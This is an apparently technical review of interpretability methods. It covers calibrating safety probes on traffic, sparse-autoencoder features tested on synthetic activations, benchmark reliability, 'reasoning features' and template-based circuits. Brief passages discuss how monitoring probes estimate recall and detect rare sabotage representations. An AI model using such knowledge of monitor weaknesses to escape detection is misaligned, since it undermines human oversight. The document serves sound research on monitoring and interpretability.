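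When the ranking does hold up, a developer can set the threshold on a large sample of recent traffic. If harmful conversations are rare, nearly all of the sample is harmless, so flagging the top 0.1% gives a false-alarm rate close to 0.1% without any labels. Recall is harder to estimate because that requires real harmful examples. If a team has found 20 and the probe catches 18, the 95% interval for its recall is about 70% to 97%. The estimate will also be too high if the team used the probe to find those 20, because they would have missed cases that the probe didn't flag.

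## Does the substrate change which sparse-autoencoder features look real?

Unlike a monitoring probe, a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets its name only after training, usually from the texts that activate it most. The name can depend heavily on which texts the researchers searched.

### One neuron, several meanings

This problem predates the current interest in SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper represented each sentence by a single activation vector from BERT's last layer, whose entries are called neurons. For each neuron, it listed the sentences with the highest values in several collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection.

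| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had searched only Quora would have called it a neuron for the meaning of songs.

To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was the ten that most activated a neuron or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 14% of random samples. But they also found one for 82% of random directions, which have no special role in BERT. So a clear theme among the top sentences is very weak evidence that a model uses a direction to represent that theme.

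The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and the top ten sentences for any direction lie at one edge of the collection, so they are often close together and share a topic. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so another collection has different sentences at its edge. The top sentences for a direction can therefore share one topic in one collection and a different topic in another, even if the direction represents neither.

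Unusual sentences worsen the illusion but don't fully explain it. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them, and even when they removed the furthest 10%. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

Reading top examples from one collection is a poor way to find directions whose meaning carries over to others. A better procedure uses the whole range of activations. The researchers sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than the 0.06% expected if the collections had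 nothing in common, so some of BERT's directions do have a meaning that carries over.

Unlike a BERT neuron, an SAE unit is trained to be inactive on most inputs, which could well make its meaning clearer. But researchers still name units mainly from the inputs that activate them most strongly, and comparisons with random directions raise problems for SAEs too.

### Activations with known features

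Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and searching more text doesn't solve that problem. Some researchers therefore build a synthetic substrate by generating activations without a language model. The resulting vectors don't represent any actual text, but the researchers know exactly which features went into each one.

The largest standard version is the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, released. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes each activation in four steps:

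1. Draw a number g_i from a bell curve for every feature, and switch the feature on if g_i is above a threshold. If the feature should be on with probability p_i, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i).
2. Give each active feature a strength c_i, usually around 4 or 5.
3. Switch off features that break the rules of a hierarchy.
4. Multiply each remaining feature's direction d_i by its strength and add them up with a constant: a = Σ c_i d_i + b.

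About 34 features are active at a time. The commonest have a base rate of 40%, and the rarest 0.05%.

The first step introduces correlation, because the numbers g_i aren't independent. If two features are each on 5% of the time, both thresholds are 1.64. Both features are then on 0.25% of the time if their g values are independent, and about 1.2% of the time if their g values correlate at 0.5.

The hierarchy arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be on only when its parent "dog" is on, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other. Because an SAE has to use few units at once, it can represent a golden retriever with a single unit that points along "dog plus golden retriever" and leave the "dog" unit off, which is called feature absorption. A researcher who reads the "dog" unit's top examples would see dogs and not notice that retrievers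 are missing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of SAE with 4,096 units, deliberately fewer than there are features. They measured reconstruction by the variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy of the activations. They measured the features themselves in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs SAE directions with true ones and averages their cosine similarity, while F1 measures how accurately a unit fires when its feature is on. The results reproduce several findings from real language models:

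- Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested parts of the dictionary to work by themselves, have the best features but poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose units one at a time, have the best reconstruction but poor features.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK, two popular rules for deciding which units stay active, perform about equally well.
- Allowing more active units makes a unit miss its feature less often but fire wrongly more often.
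- Ordinary probes detect features better than SAE units do.

Matching-pursuit SAEs apparently behave this way on the benchmark because they exploit overlap between feature directions. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more, which should make reconstruction harder, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations better while recovering the features worse. Nobody could have established this on a real model, where the overlap is fixed and the features are unknown.

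### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a simpler set of artificial activations, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of units and of active units. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were thousands of times more frequent than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

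Unequal frequencies account for much of this gap. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, and in this experiment the top 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity. An SAE can therefore explain half of the variance while missing the other 92% of features. For a safety researcher looking for something rare, such as a representation of sabotage, variance explained is nearly useless for judging whether the dictionary contains it.

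When every feature was equally frequent, the mismatch between variance explained and features recovered was even larger. Three types of SAE still explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. This can happen because 3,200 directions fill a 100-dimensional space quite densely. The best of 3,200 random directions captures about 12% of any given vector's squared length, so 20 well-chosen directions can capture most of it even if none of them matches a true feature.

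TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in that version, while BatchTopK recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active units, which applies to every input rather than on average over a batch. Because this difference is small, the result may depend on details of training as much as on what each architecture can learn.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

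Korznikov and colleagues then moved to real activations, mainly from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Without known features, they asked whether standard benchmarks can distinguish a trained SAE from one with an important part left random. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that units write are random, and training only determines when units fire and how strongly.
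- In the nearly frozen decoder, each direction may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite a unit, and training sets only its threshold and the direction it writes.

In the headline result, the baselines match trained SAEs on how well a language model can describe the units (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline scores come from different baselines. The table shows the BatchTopK results at layer 12, averaged over three training runs. Detection means using the most relevant unit or units to classify texts, with chance at 0.5. Editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its other attributes.

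| SAE | Variance explained | Detection, one unit | Detection, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE is too strong, because none does so on every metric. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts significantly better in 21 and edited facts significantly better in 20. The gaps are still small, considering that the baseline SAEs' directions are supposed to be random.

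The baselines are also only partly random. In both versions with a constrained decoder, training freely determines when each unit fires, which is what detection measures and what determines a unit's top examples. The required cosine similarity of 0.8 also allows a direction to be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times something learned. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random start, but a unit with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature could still be useful. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, while detection hardly changed.

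The frozen encoder is the better test of whether units fire for meaningful reasons. It kept about 62% of the trained SAE's gain over chance in single-unit detection, and about 30% of its units had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy. Since its firing patterns come from random weights, this resembles the themes that annotators found for random directions in BERT. The dictionary also has 73,728 units, so almost any concept will be tracked by some of them by chance.

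Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as criticism of the benchmarks and not as a verdict on SAEs. If a metric gives 0.72 to a trained SAE and 0.69 to a partly random one, a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that the trained SAE has found the model's features, but the similar scores don't show that it has learned nothing.

### Which benchmarks track quality?

A benchmark could still be useful if better SAEs reliably score higher. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for SAEBench, the standard collection. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, where their true quality is known, and built artificial versions of three of the benchmarks:

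- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on a few SAE units.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the units most relevant to one class and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It then removes the units most related to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

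The table shows the rank correlation between benchmark scores and MCC for features that the SAEs had room to learn.

| Benchmark | Few units (1 or 10) | Many units (16 or 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks SAE quality reasonably well. TPP scores with ten units, the usual setting, have no relation to quality. They tracked quality better on features too rare for the SAE to have learned (0.42), where a good benchmark should show no relation. SCR looks acceptable with ten units, but even then an artificial SAE with perfect features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 units, better SAEs tend to score worse.

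Results from a real model support the same conclusion. As Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations, their TPP and SCR scores with 500 units fell. If those scores tracked SAE quality, this would mean that training damages the SAEs. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable metric overall. Repeating it on the same SAE with new random seeds changed the score by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 units.

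Even reliable metrics don't consistently distinguish the small differences that SAE developers usually care about. When Chanin compared four variants of one architecture, the best variant on several metrics was different for each of three training seeds. The metrics' rankings of those variants were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed greatly. Sparse probing with 16 units saturated too early on the artificial data. Nearly every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

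Two popular benchmarks, automatic descriptions of units and fact editing, require real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. This is unfortunate because a readable description is what usually convinces people that a unit is real.

### Do results on artificial activations carry over?

Every result from artificial activations depends on assumptions about real ones. SynthSAEBench assumes that each feature is one fixed direction, that features point in random directions whether or not they are related, and that simple trees capture how concepts depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features or the right amount of correlation and overlap, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

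They argue that the benchmark is nevertheless a fair minimum test, because an SAE that can't find features when every feature is a direction by construction is very unlikely to find them in a language model. This holds only if the artificial problem is easier, which is likely but not certain. They estimate that the benchmark's directions overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the real model has far fewer features, they may be easier to separate than the benchmark's.

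Passing Korznikov and colleagues' artificial-feature test is weaker evidence than failing it. TopK was by far the best type of SAE at recovering the artificial features, but on Gemma activations its partly random versions came about as close to its trained version as those of other types did to theirs. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified setting.

Conclusions about benchmarks can also depend on the synthetic data used. When Chanin varied the synthetic model's properties, the rank correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only one version could have endorsed or dismissed SCR, depending on the version. The case against SCR is convincing mainly because SCR also gives unreliable results on a real model, and the case for sparse probing is stronger because real-model results support it too.

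SynthSAEBench reproduces five patterns already seen in language models. The contrast between Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs also persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy. These results are good evidence that the benchmark captures some of what makes real activations difficult. Finding a new pattern in the benchmark first and then confirming it in language models would be better evidence.

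### SAE units and ordinary probes

When a concept has labels, training a probe on the raw activations is a practical alternative to using an SAE. An SAE might still help when labels are scarce or wrong, since a classifier on a few meaningful units is less able to fit noise. That classifier might also transfer better, if the units represent concepts rather than quirks of the training set.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested these hopes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). By Chanin's account, probes on SAE units did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were noisy, and under covariate shift, where test inputs differ from training inputs. The covariate shift result matters most for choosing a substrate, since using SAE units doesn't appear to remove the need for training data that resembles the target.

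SAEs also trail probes in SynthSAEBench, where every artificial feature is a direction. Logistic-regression probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while units in the best SAEs reached about 0.88. This makes it less compelling to explain the gap on real concepts by saying that they aren't directions and so a dictionary of directions can't capture them.

That comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage because the probes had labels for each feature, whereas an SAE unit counts as active whenever its value is above zero, with no threshold tuned to the feature. Chanin's near-perfect classification with 16 units suggests that most of the information survives in the SAE but is spread across several units. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to read one unit as one concept than for someone who only wants a detector, who can combine units or, more simply, use a raw probe.

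### Are "reasoning features" about reasoning?

Researchers also pick units out of a dictionary by contrasting texts. To find features for reasoning, for example, they compare texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and keep the units whose activity differs most. But reasoning texts are also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such units respond to the words alone. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 units that best separated written-out reasoning from general web text. For each unit, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most into passages of web text.

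In every combination, between 45% and 90% of the units became significantly more active, including those with weak effects. The table shows two of the combinations, both with difficult mathematics problems as the reasoning text.

| Effect of inserting words | Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 23 | 66 |
| Medium | 6 | 9 |
| Small | 16 | 14 |
| Negligible | 55 | 11 |

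Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted only the strongest effect, which makes small effects more likely to appear. This selection is less likely to explain the large effects. If adding three words to an unrelated web page strongly activates a feature, that feature's activity is poor evidence that the model is reasoning.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 units that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what each unit detects and to write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the unit, and paraphrased reasoning that should not. Many units responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or to formal academic framing such as "We are given". They classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features.

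That zero is hard to interpret because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many units with an uncontroversial meaning might also fail such a thorough search. Running the same procedure on one of those, such as a unit for the Byzantine Empire, would show how strict it is. A unit that responds to certain words could also still be connected with reasoning, since a model has to detect reasoning from the words in the text. The paraphrases are better evidence on this point because they keep the reasoning and change the words.

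The choice of texts may be part of the problem. Worked mathematics and general web pages differ in topic, format and source as well as in reasoning. The benchmark questions and chat messages that misled probes for evaluation awareness had a similar problem. Comparing answers to the same questions, some with a real chain of inference and some without, but all with similar connecting words, might select different units.

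Ma and colleagues suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty, which favors few active units, is another cause. Suppose that reasoning text always adds 1 along a direction for "wait", and that the reasoning itself adds 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have the same length. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient and sets anything smaller to zero, "wait" keeps a value of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning coefficients become zero.

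This explains how an SAE could select the cue, but it assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. It also means that failing to find a reasoning unit is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single units and allow that the information may be spread over many.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to score methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them. Difference-of-means directions were best at detection and asking for the concept in the prompt was best at steering, so a paper that reported only one task would recommend a different method depending on which task it chose. SAEs were not competitive on either.

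The partly random SAEs show how such a reversal can happen. In the table above, the frozen decoder is better than the nearly frozen one at detecting concepts with a single unit (0.692 against 0.659) but much worse at editing (0.554 against 0.728). Detection uses only a unit's activity, which the SAE can still learn when its decoder is frozen. Editing also uses the direction that the unit writes back into the model, and in the frozen decoder those directions are random.

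Steering results also need controls. Ma and colleagues added each of the top three "reasoning" units of Gemma-3-12B to the model's activations at twice its highest observed value. Accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The largest drop is 24 points, although they describe the changes as minimal or negative. Either the unit that caused it interferes with something the model needs, or adding a vector that large damages the model in almost any direction. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

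## Do circuits found on templates hold on natural text?

Steering often pushes activations further than the model ever does by itself. Activation replacement, also called activation patching, is a gentler intervention that replaces an activation on one input with the corresponding activation the model computed on another. Researchers use it to find circuits, which are subsets of a model's components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which process each token separately. The connections between components are called edges.

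### One pair and one swap

Take the openings "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts built *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods that intervene on activations, from templates for pairs like this. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, adapted those templates to study Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Their basic experiment has three steps:

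1. Run the model on both openings and record its activations.
2. Run it on the singular opening again, but give some components the activations they had at the same positions in the plural one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are".

The preference is the agreement gap, G = log(p(is) / p(are)), and the result of the swap is

sufficiency = (G_singular − G_swapped) / (G_singular − G_plural)

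Yao and colleagues averaged over many pairs, half starting from the singular opening and half from the plural. The gap was 3.48 before the swap, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. It was −3.48 for the partner sentences and −2.30 after the swap. Swapping a few components therefore moved the gap by 5.78, compared with 6.96 for changing the noun itself, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

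They also measured necessity, the share of the gap that disappears when the components' activations are replaced with their averages. The gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%.

The swap is easy to interpret because both openings have five tokens and differ only in the second. A swap at "cabinet" can bring over only the subject's number. If the other sentence were "The old keys were lost", the fifth token would be "lost", and the swap would also bring over a different word with a different grammatical role. Yao and colleagues used only nouns that are a single token in both singular and plural, so that the positions always matched. A natural sentence rarely has a counterpart that matches it this closely, which is why most circuit studies use templates.

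### When both names repeat

The best-known circuit found on templates identifies indirect objects. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small that does this. They said it lists the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this explanation by adding "Mary was happy" before the last sentence. This makes both names occur twice, so the algorithm would remove both and leave no name to output. A second version also added "Mary sat on a bench", making "Mary" the most repeated name. The researchers expected the algorithm to suppress "Mary" and output "John".

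The table shows the average log-probability advantage of the right name over the wrong one for 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness is the circuit's advantage divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

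The model still mostly succeeds when Mary is mentioned twice, giving her name about 89% of the probability it assigns to the two names. More surprisingly, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers evaluate circuits, which is by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. In the original prompts only John repeats, so the circuit includes the edges that carry information from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but not the corresponding edges for Mary. On the new prompts, the evaluation removes the information that Mary has repeated too. The circuit then suppresses John every time, which happens to be right, while the full model has both signals and is less certain.

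The new circuits that the researchers found on the altered prompts contained all 26 components and 110 edges of the old circuit, plus ten edges for each extra mention of Mary. They had a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. So the components carried over to the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm didn't. Both the model and the new circuit did better when Mary was the first name in the prompt, which the algorithm doesn't account for.

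These are small changes to one template, though, and the search for extra edges started from the old circuit. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses its components on close variants of a prompt, but much weaker evidence that it reuses them to identify indirect objects in ordinary prose.

### Different templates, different circuits

Larger changes to the template can produce a very different circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150 = 0.33.

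For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed by template on tasks about indirect objects and comparing years. Wu and colleagues argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

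The agreement templates don't all require the same processing. In 6 of the 15, the noun that changes is the last word before the verb, as in "The teachers said the parent". In the others, other words come between that noun and the verb, as in "The teacher from the parents", so the model has to carry the noun's number across them. A head that moves information from an earlier token is essential in the second case but may matter little in the first. If the two groups follow this division, their lack of overlap is less surprising.

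Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a circuit seems to favour the wrong verb form. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb. The full model gave singular verbs 0.12 more probability than plural verbs, but the circuit gave plural verbs 0.22 more than singular ones.

This doesn't show that the circuit pushed towards the plural, because everything outside the circuit kept its activations from the partner prompt, which ends in "parents" and calls for a plural verb. A circuit with no effect would leave that plural preference in place. Swapping the circuits in the other direction worked fairly well, with a preference of 0.26 for the right verbs, compared with 0.35 in the full model.

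Training a model with most of its weights set to zero makes circuits smaller, but apparently doesn't make templates share a circuit. On a Python task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance.

### An agreement circuit that carried over

Yao and colleagues got a much more encouraging result for the same grammatical task. They found their circuit using 400 pairs with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "The guard near the doctors". It contains 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject, the head carries the grammatical number to the last token before the verb, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

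They then tested the same circuit on other sentences.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Openings from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The 80 Wikipedia openings include "The walls of the nave" and "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005". The circuit did almost as well on these as on the template, even though their vocabulary is far more varied and some are much longer. The circuit is therefore unlikely to depend on the template's 16 subject nouns.

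But these openings are only partly natural. The researchers wrote a partner for each one by switching its subject between singular and plural, which produced oddities like "The affair of the CWGC". They also chose subjects that are single tokens and changed past-tense verbs to the present. Most of the openings have the form "The X of Y", so they are close in structure to the original template. They are good evidence that the circuit works with new words, but they cover only a narrow range of English sentence structures.

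The researchers replaced activations across templates, matching positions by their role (such as subject or last token before the verb) because the openings have different lengths. Activations from the three longer templates worked well in "The guard", with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%, but activations from "The guard" reached only 53% to 59% in the longer templates.

One possible reason is that the subject in "The guard" is also the last token before the verb, so the model doesn't have to move the subject's number to another position. The head's activation might then carry a weaker number signal than a longer sentence needs. This asymmetry is a reason not to use the shortest template to decide which components matter.

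The circuit also failed when the researchers added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, compared with 81% to 88% for five other changes, such as adding an adjective or an opening phrase. The model still strongly preferred the right verb, so other components must contribute more in these sentences. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons selecting the verb form may work only directly after a noun phrase.

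These results contradict Wu and colleagues' less directly than it may seem. The two studies used different models. Yao and colleagues also tested whether one circuit still works on other templates, while Wu and colleagues mostly compared the edges of circuits found separately. Yao and colleagues don't claim their circuit is complete. A second head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the number signal, and a search on another template might rank them higher.

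### Rewording compared with resampling

Different examples from the same template can yield different circuits. Low overlap between the circuits found on two templates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits from two samples of the same template overlap.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made this comparison for prompts that ask a model to judge a text. They built pairs from five existing datasets, including Yelp reviews and the CoLA grammaticality judgements. When they paraphrased the instructions and searched for circuits again, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped. Renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt reduced the overlap noticeably more than paraphrasing did.

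The paraphrases changed the instructions but not the reviews or sentences being judged, so this is a milder test than replacing "The teacher from the parents" with "The teachers said the parent". It also measures overlap between circuits, so it doesn't show that the original circuit would produce the right judgement on a paraphrased prompt, although that seems likely.

Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. Feldhus and colleagues studied grammaticality judgements in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, comparing prompts for a rating from 1 to 5 with prompts for a category. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, 3 were used for both formats, 9 only for the rating and 5 only for the category. They propose that the model first computes a shared judgement and then converts it to the requested format. If so, two circuits can differ in most of their heads and still share the part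 that computes the judgement.

### Why overlap and function disagree

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give the most direct comparison of overlap with function in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on related variants, and counted it as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

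| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

A Jaccard index of 0.54 means that two circuits of equal size share about 70% of their edges. The first two rows have nearly the same overlap, so a researcher can't use overlap to predict whether transfer will work in both directions. Overlap is lower when neither circuit transfers, but seven pairs are too few to set a cut-off.

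The 86 one-way pairs call for some caution, because even a small measurable loss counts as a failure, so the circuit may still have worked reasonably well. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, recalling which object is in which box. Some losses on that task were large, however. In a Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

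Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, because models often have several routes to the same output. Suppose a model carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural along two parallel paths, either of which is enough to produce the right verb. Path A scores slightly higher on one template and path B on another. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring path will return two circuits with no edges in common, although each would work on both templates. Feldhus and colleagues report something like this in the larger models they studied, where the top-ranked edges varied between halves of the data but the components stayed largely the same.

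A few missing edges can also greatly change how a circuit performs. The original indirect-object circuit contains 92% of the edges in the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for prompts that mention Mary twice. The missing 8% carry the information that Mary is repeated, and without them the circuit outperforms the model instead of matching it.

A circuit that performs well isn't necessarily a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of arithmetic problems and box questions. The table shows how faithful that circuit is on each task, alongside circuits found on one task alone.

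| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but 70% of its edges belong to only one of the two separate circuits. It is mostly two mechanisms added together, much as a truth probe trained on several datasets can be a sum of separate directions. A researcher who finds a circuit on varied natural text could likewise mistake several mechanisms for one.

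Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a circuit on a template that wasn't used to find it. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before the search by which edges matter most for each. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

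### Do methods rank alike on templates and existing questions?

Even if circuits change with the substrate, templates might still be good enough for choosing a method of finding them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, includes templated tasks such as identifying indirect objects, as well as ARC, an existing set of school science questions. Across the benchmark, the best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to keep.

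That overall result is some reason to try these methods first on a new task, but it doesn't show that the full order is the same on templates and on ARC. Testing this would require ranking the methods separately on each and calculating Kendall's tau. Also, although the ARC questions come from an existing test, the benchmark presents them as multiple-choice prompts in a format as fixed as a template's, with controlled changes to the options, because the interventions still need aligned pairs.

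Two closely related methods can rank differently even across templated tasks. Wu and colleagues compared their own method, CEAP, with an established one, EAP-IG, on GPT-2 XL. CEAP needed fewer edges to reproduce the model's behaviour on nearly all the agreement templates, but neither method was clearly better on indirect objects or on comparing years. With differences this small, a developer should compare the methods on the kind of input they plan to study.

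### Using a mechanism and using it often

A successful swap on a template shows that the model's output on those inputs depends on the swapped components, which a grammar probe alone can't show. But the swap doesn't show how often the model relies on those components in ordinary text.

Every opening in Yao and colleagues' experiments stops just before a verb that must agree with its subject, so the template always creates a situation where the circuit can act. In ordinary text, most tokens aren't such verbs, and earlier sentences may already make a verb's form predictable. If an adverb comes before the verb, the circuit controls much less of the outcome. The 82% sufficiency on Wikipedia openings is the average share of the agreement gap that the swap moved, not the share of Wikipedia sentences in which the circuit operates.

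Counting how often the components are active wouldn't answer the question either. Yao and colleagues confirmed with 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns that the ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns in general. These neurons would presumably also respond to "doctors" in "She thanked the doctors", where no verb agrees with it, so their activity would overstate how often the model uses them for agreement.

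Researchers could get a better estimate by removing the circuit while the model reads a random sample of ordinary text. They would replace the circuit's components with their average activations at every token and record which predictions change. This method doesn't need a paired sentence for each input, so it doesn't favor sentences that resemble a template. It could still miss cases where other components compensate for the loss.

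The experiment would also need a control, because removing components can damage predictions for unrelated reasons. When Feldhus and colleagues removed the shared judging components from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on physics questions fell from 53% to 38%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components instead lowered it to 23%. The first drop is therefore poor evidence that the judging components have a special role in answering physics questions.
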